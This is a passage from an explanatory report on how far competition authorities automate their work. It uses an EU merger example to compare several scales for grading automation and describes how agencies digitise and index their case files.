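# Levels of automation in the decisions of competition authorities and regulators

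## What a competition case involves and where a machine can take part

Competition authorities are public bodies that enforce the law against cartels, abuses of market power and harmful mergers. They and other regulators that investigate or decide cases under public law (together, "agencies") gather evidence about companies, apply legal tests to it and issue decisions that can cost those companies a great deal. Software has become an ordinary part of this work in under a decade. A level of automation is a grade for how much of a task a machine does and how much a person does, and several scales of such grades exist. A grade means little unless the task is specified, and a competition case involves many different tasks.

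A cartel is an agreement among competitors to stop competing by fixing prices, dividing up customers or settling in advance who will win a public tender (bid rigging). Abuse of market power usually concerns one strong company that uses its position to shut out rivals or exploit customers. Both are infringements and can lead to fines. Fines in the jurisdictions covered by a law firm's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) totalled $7.7 billion in 2025, the highest since 2021, though a few very large cases accounted for the rise. In merger control, two companies that have broken no law want to combine, and the agency must judge beforehand whether customers will be worse off.

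Cartel and merger cases start differently. Members of a cartel hide it, so an agency either waits for someone to come forward or looks for evidence itself. In *Future Challenges for Automation in Competition Law Enforcement*, the legal scholars Hofmann and Lorenzoni (2023) class leniency programmes, under which a cartel member confesses in return for lighter treatment, as a reactive method. They class market studies and screening as proactive methods. Screening means searching market or tender data for signs that a case is worth opening. An agency doesn't have to search for large mergers, because the law requires the companies to report them. A merger filing is therefore the easier case to follow from beginning to end.

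### One merger, from filing to aftermath

Suppose that two makers of hospital beds, with worldwide sales of €4.1 billion and €1.6 billion, agree to merge. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the Merger Regulation, determines whether they must notify the European Commission. Companies must notify if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, unless every company earns more than two thirds of its EU turnover in one and the same member state. (A second, lower set of thresholds applies to deals that spread over at least three member states.) The bed makers sell €1.5 billion and €600 million in the EU, across many countries, so they have to notify.

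When a case opens, the companies submit a notification with their turnover, their products and their account of the markets. An official, meaning any person in the agency who handles or decides a case, checks whether the deal falls within the Regulation, whether the information is complete, and whether the merger qualifies for the simplified procedure. The European Commission's *Mergers procedures* describes that procedure as a routine check for deals unlikely to cause significant problems. This stage produces a public notice of the case and a deadline, which starts to run only on the working day after complete information arrives. The companies may not complete the merger in the meantime. Because the deadline is the same for simple and difficult deals, the Commission tends to do much of the work with the companies before they formally file, according to Chambers' practice guide *Merger Control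 2026* (2026). Software can compare the figures with the thresholds and look for gaps in the form. It can also help agencies find deals that companies failed to report. May (2026), in *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities*, notes that agencies have long learned of acquisitions through email alerts based on data collected automatically from websites.

The investigation begins with a phase of 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks to take over the case. Officials send questions to the bed makers, their competitors and their customers. They have to judge whom to ask and whom to believe, which is difficult because a rival may oppose a merger that would make its competitors more efficient and welcome one that would let everybody raise prices. If the Commission still has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days. Late offers of remedies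 extend this to 105, and the companies and the Commission can add up to 20 more, for a maximum of 125 working days unless the clock stops because a company has held back information. Officials gather more evidence in this phase. Global Competition Review lists internal company documents, extensive economic data, more detailed questionnaires and site visits. The resulting file may be too large for any one official to read, and programs that sort or read documents are most obviously useful for producing and searching it.

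In the legal assessment, officials use the file to reach a conclusion. They first define the market by asking, for example, whether intensive care beds compete with ordinary ward beds and whether Spanish hospitals buy from Polish factories. Then they ask whether the merger would "significantly impede effective competition", the test in Article 2 of the Merger Regulation. The same article lists what they must weigh, including the companies' market position, the alternatives open to customers, barriers to entry and technical progress. A combined share of no more than 25% indicates that a merger is harmless, but above that figure officials cannot decide the case from a number alone. The list of considerations is also growing. On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new guidelines for mergers that companies notify from 1 January 2027. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to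 reflect changing global realities* (2026), they give officials detailed guidance on effects on innovation and investment, on sustainability and resilience, and on benefits that may take longer to appear.

All of this concerns a market that does not exist yet. Hofmann and Lorenzoni, using merger control as their example, point out that an algorithm based on past correlations may work well for analysing past markets but is difficult to apply to future ones. A model can estimate how hospitals reacted to earlier price rises, but past sales data may contain nothing about whether a start-up with a promising prototype would have become a serious rival. If the Commission still has doubts at the end of its assessment, it sends the companies a statement of objections, which sets out the case against the merger. The companies then have the right to see the evidence the Commission holds, known as access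 to the file, and can reply.

The European Commission can clear the merger, clear it subject to remedies that the companies have offered, or prohibit it. Its decision must include a statement of reasons that explains the facts and law on which it relies. Prohibitions are rare. More than 90% of cases end in the first phase, by the Commission's own account, and over the past ten years it has approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed, 95% of them without conditions, as The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reported. These figures make routine clearance an attractive target for automation, but they also make a program's performance hard to evaluate. A program that answered "clear without conditions" to every filing would have agreed with the Commission about 95 times in 100 but missed every merger that called for remedies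 or prohibition.

Monitoring follows if the clearance has conditions. If the bed makers promised to sell a factory, for example, an official has to judge whether the proposed buyer will really compete. If the companies break a condition, the Commission may order them to undo the merger, and it may revoke a clearance that rests on their incorrect information. Chambers count only one revocation for incorrect information, Sanofi/Synthélabo in 1999, and the Commission cleared that merger, with conditions, after a new notification. A program can check some conditions more easily than the sale of a factory. Hofmann and Lorenzoni mention an order that forbids an online company to show certain links or advertisements, which a program can verify by inspecting the web pages.

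### Who has the last word

The Commission both investigates and decides. If it prohibited the bed merger, the prohibition would bind the companies, and they would have to go to the General Court, and ultimately the Court of Justice, to challenge it. The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice cannot prohibit a merger itself. To stop one against the companies' will, it has to sue in a federal court and persuade a judge, who hears the companies' witnesses and experts as well as the government's.

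At the Commission, a machine-generated economic forecast or draft paragraph can go straight into a binding decision once an official approves it, and a court reviews it later only if somebody sues. In the United States, the same forecast is at most part of one side's case, and opposing lawyers can question the expert who relies on it before a judge prohibits anything. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, in a passage that Hofmann and Lorenzoni quote, imagined the Antitrust Division using machine learning to predict a merger's effects and perhaps automating its review entirely. Even with a fully automated review, a judge would still have to decide whether to prohibit the merger.

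Judicial review offers less protection, however, when an error leads an agency not to act. When the Antitrust Division sees no problem with a merger, it ordinarily does not go to court, so no judge would review a mistaken forecast that the deal is harmless. The Commission has to issue a clearance, which a competitor may be able to challenge. But if either agency's software never flags a market in which a cartel operates, there may be no decision for a court to review.

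### Three kinds of software

Rule-based software applies conditions that a programmer has written in advance, which suits the turnover test well. The program adds the bed makers' worldwide sales, compares the sum with €5 billion, compares each company's EU sales with €250 million, checks the two-thirds exception and returns an answer that anyone can retrace line by line. Schrepel's *Computational Antitrust* traces the ambition behind such programs to Leibniz, who hoped in the seventeenth century that people in dispute would sit down and calculate. The difficulty for Leibniz and his successors was that law is written in natural language, which nobody has managed to codify completely.

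In machine learning, developers give a program many past examples, such as tenders they have labelled as rigged or honest, instead of writing out the conditions. The program adjusts its internal weights until its outputs fit the labels, then scores new tenders. It can detect patterns that no economist specified, but it can also flag honest bidders or miss guilty ones. It needs enough examples both with and without collusion, and these are scarce. The French authority told Hofmann and Lorenzoni that its experiments were hard "because there is no training data set".

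A large language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can therefore summarise a contract, answer questions about a file or draft a passage of a decision. May stresses that such generative AI, which produces text or other content, can do this with little task-specific programming, whereas older tools depended on keywords or predefined data. The same models can write fluent but false sentences, which in legal work may include references to judgments that no court gave.

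### Supporting a decision and taking it

Any kind of software can support a decision or take it, depending on what happens to its output. Suppose a program scores the bed merger as low-risk. If an official then reads the filing and decides independently, the program has supported the decision. If the score itself triggers the clearance, the decision is fully automated, because it has legal effect and no person considers it before the agency issues it. Whether an agency may do this depends on the law that governs it. Much real practice will fall between these two cases. If an official clears whatever the program marks as harmless, the official legally takes the decisions even though the program's output determines the outcome. Hofmann and Lorenzoni therefore speak of semi-automated decision-making, and they warn that a system can narrow an official's choices merely by structuring the information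 the official sees.

How much a machine could sensibly take over also depends on the rule. Some rules fix the outcome once the facts are known. Article 10(6) of the Merger Regulation, for example, treats a merger as cleared if the Commission does not decide by its deadline, so applying it only requires checking dates. The turnover thresholds also fix the outcome, but the facts can be harder to establish. Turnover excludes rebates, value added tax and sales within the same group, and the group includes any business whose affairs the company has the right to manage. Establishing that right may take a careful reading of a shareholders' agreement, so a program could do the arithmetic correctly but on the wrong figures.

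Other rules give officials discretion to choose among several lawful outcomes. An agency has a great deal of discretion over which suspected cartels to pursue. In merger cases, the Commission has it wherever the Regulation provides that it "may" act, for instance by attaching conditions to a clearance or ordering companies to dissolve an unlawful merger. Under the central test, the Commission "shall" declare a merger incompatible if it would significantly impede effective competition, so officials have no choice once they have made that finding. But the finding itself requires judgment. EU courts allow the Commission a margin in complex economic assessments, and two careful officials could read the same file on hospital beds, disagree, and each write a decision that would survive in court. If an agency let a program supply the answer, some of that choice would pass to whoever selected the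 program's training cases, perhaps years earlier and without hospital beds in mind. For a similar reason, Hofmann and Lorenzoni expected case handlers to continue preparing final decisions, though they did not rule out that generative AI would help with the drafting.

### How far automation has reached

Hofmann and Lorenzoni divide enforcement into initiation, investigation, decision-making, and finally implementation or monitoring. Legal assessment spans two of these phases, since they place market definition in the investigation and the final appraisal in decision-making. In 2021 and 2022 Lorenzoni interviewed the authorities of Belgium, France, Italy, Greece, Luxembourg and Sweden. The Commission and the German and Estonian authorities answered in writing, and the two scholars relied on public information for Britain and Spain. They found that agencies mostly used automated systems in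 a single phase of a procedure, especially in initiation, where screening helps to set the agenda. Some agencies might use different tools in successive phases, but Hofmann and Lorenzoni thought it would be quite unusual to automate a whole procedure.

That sample is small, European and now out of date. The interviews took place before language models came into general use; OpenAI launched ChatGPT only in late 2022. Schrepel wrote in 2021 that competition agencies rarely used computational tools of any sort. The division into phases remains more useful than the finding, because an agency may automate heavily at the opening of a case and hardly at all at the decision, and a single grade for the entire case would hide this difference.

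According to Wolters Kluwer's *Competition Agencies Compute. The Law Still Assumes They Read*, by 2026 all 27 national competition agencies in the EU, the Commission's competition department and most agencies elsewhere relied on computational tools. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *Fifth Computational Antitrust Report, launch conference in Paris* (2026), which announced a collection of accounts from 30 agencies, described language models as having moved from general office use into case work. How widely agencies use them in cases is less certain. May doubted that agencies were deploying generative AI as broadly as they were considering it, and *Computational Antitrust Worldwide* (Schrepel and Ribera Martinez, 2026) concluded from the 30 accounts that access to data limited agencies more than technique did.

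## Scales for grading automation

An agency that has bought a better search engine and one that receives draft decisions from a language model can both truthfully report that they use AI in case work. Engineers, and later lawyers, have drawn up scales to distinguish such arrangements. Most of these scales run from no automation to full automation, but they aren't interchangeable, because some grade what a machine can do, some grade what people allow it to do, and others grade the institution that has bought it.

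### Ten levels for work on the seabed

The oldest scale still in common use comes from marine engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. No robot could yet do such work alone. They advised adding modest computer aids and leaving planning and decisions to the human operator. Their ten levels described design options from fully manual control to a machine that does the whole job. The original table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version. The middle column below paraphrases that version, and the right-hand column applies it to an office that reviews mergers.

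| Level | What the computer does | In a merger office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An official reads the filing and decides |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The program lists every outcome open to the official |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It leaves only clearance and clearance with remedies |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends clearance, and the official writes and issues the decision |
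| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It drafts the clearance and sends it once the official approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts | It sends the clearance on Friday unless the official stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the clearance and reports to the official |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the clearance, which the official can look up |
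| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports only the clearances that it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It clears mergers with no official involved |

The steps between levels are very unequal. From level 1 to level 5, the person gives up more and more of the searching and choosing but still makes the final decision. At level 6, the machine goes ahead unless the person objects. If an official is ill and doesn't respond, a clearance is therefore held up at level 5 but goes through at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the machine acts without waiting for anybody, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

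Sheridan and Verplank's scale grades authority and the information a person needs to exercise it. Nothing in the table measures the quality of the computer's decisions, so a program that chose at random could operate at level 10, while an excellent legal model could stay at level 2.

### Grading four functions separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) keeps the idea of levels but replaces the single number with a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the same system may be highly automated in one function and mostly manual in another. In a merger office, acquisition would include collecting the filing and the market data, and analysis would include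 calculating market shares or summarising customers' replies. Selection means choosing between clearance and a deeper investigation, and implementation means issuing and publishing the decision.

Training slides from NASA illustrate what a high grade for information can mean. At a low level, a cockpit display shows the pilot all the nearby aircraft. At a high level, it shows only the one likely to be the greatest threat. The pilot decides what to do in both cases, but in the second, software has already selected what the pilot sees. Similarly, a legal search tool might list 400 earlier decisions on medical equipment, or only the three it ranks closest to the new case. An official who works from the three can reject the machine's advice but has no way of knowing that some of the other 397 went against it. Hofmann and Lorenzoni's concern about systems that narrow an official's choices by structuring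 the information belongs under the second function. A scale that records only the final decision would not register this narrowing.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. The first test is how a given level of automation affects human performance, because in their words automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An official who used to write clearances and now approves them is doing a different kind of work, and may not be good at it even if they wrote clearances well. The secondary tests are the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. By those tests, an agency could reasonably automate the reading of routine questionnaires a great deal and the choice of remedy very little, even if it used the same AI model for both.

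### From driving to legal reasoning

The best-known levels of automation are those for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six, from 0 to 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. The document covers systems that perform part or all of the driving on a sustained basis.

Lance Eliot, an AI scientist and fellow at Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, based his scale for legal AI on the levels of driving automation. In *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, Eliot (2020) complained that vendors of legal software could claim whatever they liked because no established scale existed. He proposed seven levels so that law offices could compare products and researchers could measure progress. Later that year, Eliot (2020) applied the scale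 to competition enforcement in *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)*.

| Level | SAE International, for driving | Eliot, for legal reasoning | Status that Eliot gave in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: a person does all the driving | None: paper files | In use |
| 1 | Driver assistance: the system steers or controls speed | Simple assistance: word processing, spreadsheets, online documents | Widely in use |
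| 2 | Partial: it does both while the driver watches the road | Advanced assistance: searches in ordinary language, machine learning that predicts cases | Some in use |
| 3 | Conditional: it does all the driving in set conditions, but a person must take over on request | Semi-autonomous: knowledge-based systems and machine learning for legal reasoning | Mostly prototypes and research |
| 4 | High: it also copes with its own failures in those conditions | Autonomous within a limited legal domain | "None As Yet" |
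| 5 | Full: it does so in all conditions | Autonomous across all legal domains | "None As Yet" |
| 6 | No equivalent | Superhuman legal reasoning | "Indeterminate" |

The driving scale distinguishes levels largely by who must handle a failure. At level 2 the driver supervises all the time. At level 3 the driver may stop supervising but must respond when the system signals for help, and at level 4 the system is designed not to need that help. An agency would face the same choice if it let a program clear routine mergers and pass the hard ones to an official. This would be safe only if the program could identify the hard ones.

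The driving levels also depend on conditions that the designers specify, which engineers call the operational design domain. A system may qualify for level 4 on certain roads in certain weather, and for no level outside those conditions. An agency could apply the same idea by letting a program work with little supervision on filings in which the companies do not compete with each other, and forbidding its use where their products overlap. Eliot borrowed the idea for his own level 4, in which a system reasons unaided but only within a limited area of law.

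Two further rules of J3016 are harder to apply to officials' decisions. The first excludes systems that only inform, alert or warn, since they leave the driver's task unchanged. A screening program that flags suspicious tenders would therefore not count as automation, though Parasuraman and colleagues would count it as automated analysis. The second assigns roles according to the design of the system, whatever people actually do. Drivers who stop watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on keep the role of driver, and an official who approves every draft unread would likewise keep the role of decision-maker. Such a grade records what the official is supposed to do, and only evidence about officials' behaviour can show whether they do it.

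Eliot's antitrust paper divides enforcement into six phases. In Detect, the agency continuously monitors markets for signs of unlawful conduct. It looks more closely at the more promising suspicions in Assess and fully examines those that remain in Investigate. In Recommend, it formally proposes opening a civil or criminal case, which it brings in Prosecute. Implement covers compliance with the result. Eliot pictured the phases as a funnel in which most suspects drop out early, drawing on the Justice Department's manual. This model fits US cartel enforcement better than European merger control, where the Commission does not have to detect notified mergers and does not prosecute anyone before it decides.

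Eliot criticised writers who treat enforcement as a single thing and AI as another, and he insisted that AI would enter the six phases of enforcement in different ways and at different speeds. He imagined a grid with the phases along one side and kinds of technology along the other. But he left the grid empty and gave each level a single label for antitrust as a whole, from "Rudimentary" at level 1 to "Pansophic Incisive" at level 6. An official can't tell from these labels how far a machine could help with the Assess phase as opposed to the Prosecute phase.

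The lower half of his scale is also flawed, because the examples for levels 1 to 3 are mostly techniques. In the framework paper, Eliot wanted to keep particular techniques out of the discussion because they change so quickly, and he quoted the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who ties autonomy to what a system does rather than to any specific technique. A current language model matches examples from all three levels. It is built into word processors (level 1), answers searches in ordinary language (level 2) and uses deep learning to reason about law (level 3).

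### How far an institution has come

Maturity scales grade an agency or its technology and reveal little about any one decision. A well-known example covers financial supervisors, which regulate banks and insurers. In 2019 the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, sorted their technology into four "suptech generations" (suptech is short for supervisory technology). In the first generation, staff handle data largely by hand and produce descriptive reports. The second digitises and automates some of those manual steps, for example by replacing emailed spreadsheets with a web portal that checks the figures on arrival. The third adds systems that can store and process very large and varied data. The fourth adds artificial intelligence.

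The order of the generations makes sense for a bank supervisor, which regularly receives returns from the same institutions. A competition authority gets much of its material case by case, from companies it may never deal with again. It can also subscribe to fourth-generation software while its own archive is still first-generation. The classification dates from 2019, so its last generation includes both a simple text classifier of that time and a model that drafts an entire decision.

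Eugenio Ruiz-Tagle, a former deputy head of the anti-cartel division at Chile's competition authority, wrote *From Theory to Tech* (March 2025) as a roadmap for competition agencies, with Latin America and other developing jurisdictions in mind. The first step he recommends is for an agency to organise the data it already holds. Complaints, merger filings and past investigations are often scattered among units that work more or less independently. The agency should collect them, remove errors and duplicates, convert them to compatible formats and decide who may see what. The agency then loses less knowledge when an experienced official leaves, and it can look up which methods it used in earlier cases.

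The second step is a data unit. Ruiz-Tagle's model is the British competition authority's unit, which had more than 50 engineers and scientists and combined people from different fields for each project. Its teams worked in cycles of two or four weeks and showed unfinished versions to the case handlers who would use them. He also wants to limit a data unit's role so that it doesn't end up running the agency's general computer services or conducting investigations. Few agencies are close to the British one in size. Ruiz-Tagle reports that even where data units exist, people trained in data science usually make up less than 6% of the non-administrative staff, except in Poland, where they make up 12%.

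In the third step, the new methods contribute to judicial decisions. Courts might use language models to find patterns in past judgments, and they would need rules for assessing evidence from machine learning. Ruiz-Tagle supports such tools only if human judges still decide the cases. This step depends largely on the courts, so a Chilean agency that takes its cases to a competition tribunal cannot complete the roadmap alone.

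Ruiz-Tagle proposes a plan of work but sets no thresholds for when a step is complete. Anyone using it as a scale has to judge, for instance, how much of an archive must be in order before the first step counts as done. It is still the more informative of the two for a competition agency because it includes staff and organisation, which an agency can't get by buying software.

### Capability since 2020, and authority

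Eliot's entry "None As Yet" for level 4 is out of date. By late 2026 general-purpose language models could read long case files, find earlier decisions on similar facts, apply a stated legal test and draft the reasoning. They could also carry out these steps without a person directing each one. In a limited and well-documented field, such as simple merger clearances, this is in substance what Eliot described as level 4, though a model can still get an individual case wrong.

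Progress also didn't follow the order of Eliot's scale, which places mastery of one legal domain at level 4 and versatility across all domains at level 5. Language models acquired the breadth at once, so the same model will answer questions on mergers, tenancy and inheritance. Its accuracy varies by subject and is hard to judge from the prose. The useful information for an agency is therefore how often the model is right on a particular kind of task, which a rating of level 4 or 5 doesn't provide.

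Even if the error rate on simple clearances fell to almost nothing, the model would have no more authority than before, because the Merger Regulation gives the power to decide to the Commission. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) makes a similar point about autonomous systems in general, observing that their software contains the limits designers have set on what the computer may decide. Changing those limits is therefore also up to people. Eliot's table likewise gives the machine only an advisory role, even at the superhuman level. It calls that role "Legal Assist" up to level 3, "Legal Advisor" at levels 4 and 5, and "Supra Legal Advisor" at level 6.

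Lawmakers have good reasons to be slow about moving the limits on automation. Accuracy is a reason to automate a task when the task has a right answer. Where an agency has discretion, as in choosing which suspected cartels to pursue, there is no record of correct answers to score a machine's choices against. Someone also has to answer for the choice before a court or a parliament, and that person needs to have made it.

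A capable machine can gain influence that nobody granted it. An official who has seen 500 sound drafts in a row will be tempted to skim the next one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may then reduce the official's right of approval to a formality, even though the written rules have not changed.

### One draft clearance, three grades

A company that makes hospital beds might ask an agency that can clear mergers itself to approve its purchase of a mattress maker, where the two companies' products barely overlap. A system reads the filing, retrieves twelve earlier decisions on hospital equipment and drafts a clearance with reasons. An official must approve the draft, and it then goes to the companies automatically.

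A system that carries out its own suggestion once an official agrees is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the official had to issue the decision separately, it would be at level 4. The difference may be only one button on a screen, and the official is legally responsible either way.

Grading the system on Eliot's scale requires different information. If experienced officials compared its drafts on filings of this type with their colleagues' work in a blind test and found them equally good, the system would reach level 4 for this limited domain. If officials regularly had to replace the precedents or repair the reasoning, level 3 would be fairer. The duty to obtain approval doesn't affect this grade, which depends on how well the system does the work.

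The third grade is for maturity, and the agency's place on Ruiz-Tagle's roadmap depends on how it got the system. It has taken the first two steps if it put thirty years of decisions in order, built the retrieval tool on top of them and has a data unit to maintain it, but neither step if it rented the whole product from a vendor who loaded it with published decisions. The suptech scale would put the system in the fourth generation in both cases, because it grades the technology. Ruiz-Tagle wrote the third step with courts in mind, so a drafting tool in an agency at most closely resembles it.

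The same arrangement is therefore graded 5 on the first scale, 4 on the second and "cannot tell" on the third, and all three grades are correct. Each grade can change without the others. If the agency installs a better model, the second grade may rise while the other two stay the same. If it changes the rules so that drafts go out after 48 hours unless an official objects, the first grade rises from 5 to 6, even though the model is the same. If the engineers who maintain the archive resign, the agency immediately becomes less mature, though the drafts may still look good for months.

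None of the scales would show one effect of European merger law. The Commission's silence at the deadline counts as a clearance, so an official there who never reviewed a draft recommending clearance would produce the same outcome as one who approved it. Approval is formally compulsory, but for such a draft its practical effect is closer to the right of objection at level 6, except that the companies would receive no reasoned decision if the official stayed silent.

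The grade of 5 also leaves out most of the machine's influence. Under the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, the system scores high for acquiring and analysing information, since it picked the twelve precedents and read the filing. It scores in the middle for decision selection and fairly low for implementation. An agency worried about errors would do well to check the twelve precedents first, because the official did not choose them and may not question them.

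### Objections to levels, and the replies

A Defense Science Board task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the US Department of Defense had paid for, concluded that they did not help designers much, and recommended that the department abandon the levels. The studies drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. They also implied that a vehicle could operate at one level for an entire mission. In practice, several functions run at the same time, some delegated to the computer and some needing a person, so a system can be at more than one level at once.

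According to the task force, much of the trouble came from a misreading of Sheridan. He had offered his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given time. Later planners treated them as stages of increasing difficulty and drew up programmes to advance through them. The resulting machines were brittle. They did well in the expected situations, coped badly with others and sometimes needed more people than before. Surveillance drones were one example. The military had expected to keep about 20 patrols in the air but came to demand 85 around the clock, more than the designers had provided for. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol of these "unmanned" aircraft, and grading the aircraft's automation would not have revealed that.

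The board wanted designers to ask instead which functions the machine supports at each rank from operator to commander, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what the system loses in exchange for each gain. One such trade-off is between doing a familiar task optimally and adapting to an unfamiliar one. An agency could use this approach almost unchanged. A drafting tool helps the case handler, but it may add work for a head of unit who now has to check forty fluent drafts a week. A system tuned to the simple filings of the past five years may do worst on the first merger of a new kind.

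*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, extends the critique. It notes that "autonomy" covers both self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine can have a great deal of one and little of the other. Eliot's scale and Sheridan and Verplank's differ in this same way, and a single number for "autonomy" hides the distinction.

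Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human operators of automated systems, agreed with their colleague David Kaber that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often disagree with observation. They wanted research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. A competition case is very different from a laboratory task, so there is little reason to expect a drafting tool's level of automation to predict how well officials will supervise it.

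Some experiments also support the use of levels. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that divided control between people and computers at a range of levels in a simulated task. Automating the execution of actions helped people most when everything worked normally, but it left them worse at recovering when the automation failed. An experiment that compared only "manual" and "automatic" control could not have found this. The NASA slides combine stages and levels into a single "degree of automation" and compare it to a tall tree, because the more the automation does, the harder the fall when it breaks down. A single number can therefore be informative if someone has measured the effects associated with it.

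Another reply is that people need a common vocabulary. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels. They found that specialised terms make communication more efficient, but that the levels are less clear to their audience than they should be and omit some of what that audience needs to know. They want the levels revised, but concede that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose. The catalogue entry for the international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), also lists it as due for revision. Legislators who require human approval for some decisions and permit automation for others similarly have to draw a line somewhere, which even a good analysis of trade-offs doesn't do for them.

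The critics are right to object to a single grade for a whole agency or a whole case, because it averages together things that have little to do with each other. Their arguments are much weaker against a grade for one function under stated conditions. J3016 already works roughly this way, since its levels apply to whichever feature is switched on and never to the car as a whole. The Defense Science Board's alternative also begins by allocating particular functions to the person or the computer, which is close to what Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed twelve years earlier.

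These scales came from work in which an operator controls a machine, and they describe only those two. Neither side in this dispute has addressed that gap. A regulatory decision also affects a company, its customers and its competitors, and it matters to them how serious the decision is and whether they can contest it. At level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine always tells the official what it did, but the scale doesn't specify whether the company is told. Canada's federal government has a scale that grades automated decisions by their impact on the people and businesses affected.

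### The order used from here on

The following sections cover automation in records, case selection, legal analysis and decisions, in that order. The order is only a way to organize this report, not an official standard or a measure of how far an agency has automated. Unlike Hofmann and Lorenzoni's four phases, it treats records and legal analysis as separate categories, because the tools and evidence differ so much between them, and it has no separate category for monitoring after the decision.

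The sequence has some logic, because a program can screen only those tenders that an agency holds in readable form, and legal analysis needs a case. But an agency does not have to follow it, and can buy a drafting assistant before it has ever screened a tender.

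## Digital case files and data access

Scanning paper files saves an agency storage space. To search, count or compare their contents, the agency also needs text and figures that software can read, and a record of which case each belongs to. All later tools work from this material, including any errors in it.

### Filing, case numbers and deadlines

*The Adoption of Computational Antitrust by Agencies* (Schrepel and Groza, 2022) contains agencies' own accounts of their tools. According to Argentina's account, the country's competition commission turned its paper files into electronic records in 2017, on a platform used across the government. Companies still filed on paper, so staff had to scan and upload each submission. A second system then let companies upload documents themselves, using their tax number, and follow their case online. In 2020 the commission developed a third system, Mordelon,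 for its own staff. It shows analysts the progress of their own files, directors all the files in their area, and commissioners the files of every department.

Mordelon also keeps the calendar. It flags files that will expire within fifteen days, lists the day's submissions and the past week's court rulings, and records how long each case spent at each stage. In merger control, this record-keeping can decide a case. If a European Commission official entered too late a date for the bed makers' complete notification, the 25 working days could run out and the merger could count as cleared while the calendar still showed a week left.

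The notification, the hospitals' replies and the final decision all carry the case number, so a program can link them. An agency needs this link between filing and outcome to check later whether its software's forecasts were correct, and reconstructing it years afterwards is tedious.

Small agencies can take these steps too. According to Schrepel, Malawi's competition authority replaced scattered manual procedures with a single management system in April 2025 and had put 63 matters through it by that summer. Officials are therefore using the system, but we can't tell whether cases now move faster without a figure from before the launch.

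### Turning documents into data

Suppose the bed makers' notification includes a thick annex of sales tables, and 40,000 internal emails and reports follow during the investigation. A program first has to extract their contents. Scanned pages need optical character recognition, which converts the image of a page into text. Without it, a keyword search can't find the words on the page. The US Antitrust Division pays for such scanning when it obtains paper documents, according to *Digitalisation, Innovation and Agency Effectiveness* (2021), a report by the International Competition Network, to which competition authorities around the world belong.

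The data then has to be cleaned. A German annex may give one company's EU sales as "1.500" million euros, meaning €1.5 billion. A program set to English notation would read this as €1.5 million, place the company below the €250 million threshold and classify the merger as not needing notification. An official would catch that error because the companies have just notified the merger, but the same error in one row of a market share table could remain in the final decision. Online forms prevent some of these errors by checking figures on entry, and Australia's authority has worked on a submissions portal that does this.

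Names need cleaning as well, because one supplier may appear under its brand, its legal name and an abbreviation. A program that treats these as three companies will calculate three small market shares instead of one large one. Linking the records to official registers helps. The next edition of *The Adoption of Computational Antitrust by Agencies* (Schrepel and Groza, 2023) includes an account from Armenia, whose competition authority launched a platform called e-Compete in March 2022. It draws data on shareholders, related companies, assets and revenues from other state bodies, which the authority previously had to request by letter. It also flags mergers that companies may have failed to report, though an official still has to judge whether the companies broke the law. In the bed case, a link of this kind would help to establish which subsidiaries' sales count towards the thresholds.

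Indexing then attaches a description to each document, such as its sender, date and subject. Hong Kong's authority told the ICN that its new system shows which organisations and people each document relates to and whether it duplicates another. The same email may be in thirty mailboxes, and without the index officials might read it thirty times. The Greek authority uses such descriptions as evidence in themselves. Its software extracts the senders and recipients of emails collected in surprise inspections and looks for messages sent directly from one company to another. It gives each match a certainty score, and investigators can intervene when it fails to connect an address with a company. None of this requires a language model, but a language model that drafts a paragraph on intensive care beds will need such an index to direct the official to the document behind each claim.

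Colombia's authority followed this order when it built Sherlock, its tool for public procurement (purchasing by public bodies). The first stage only captured, cleaned and organised the data and displayed simple statistics. The second stage, which the authority was still testing in 2022, added machine learning.

### How digital agencies were in 2021

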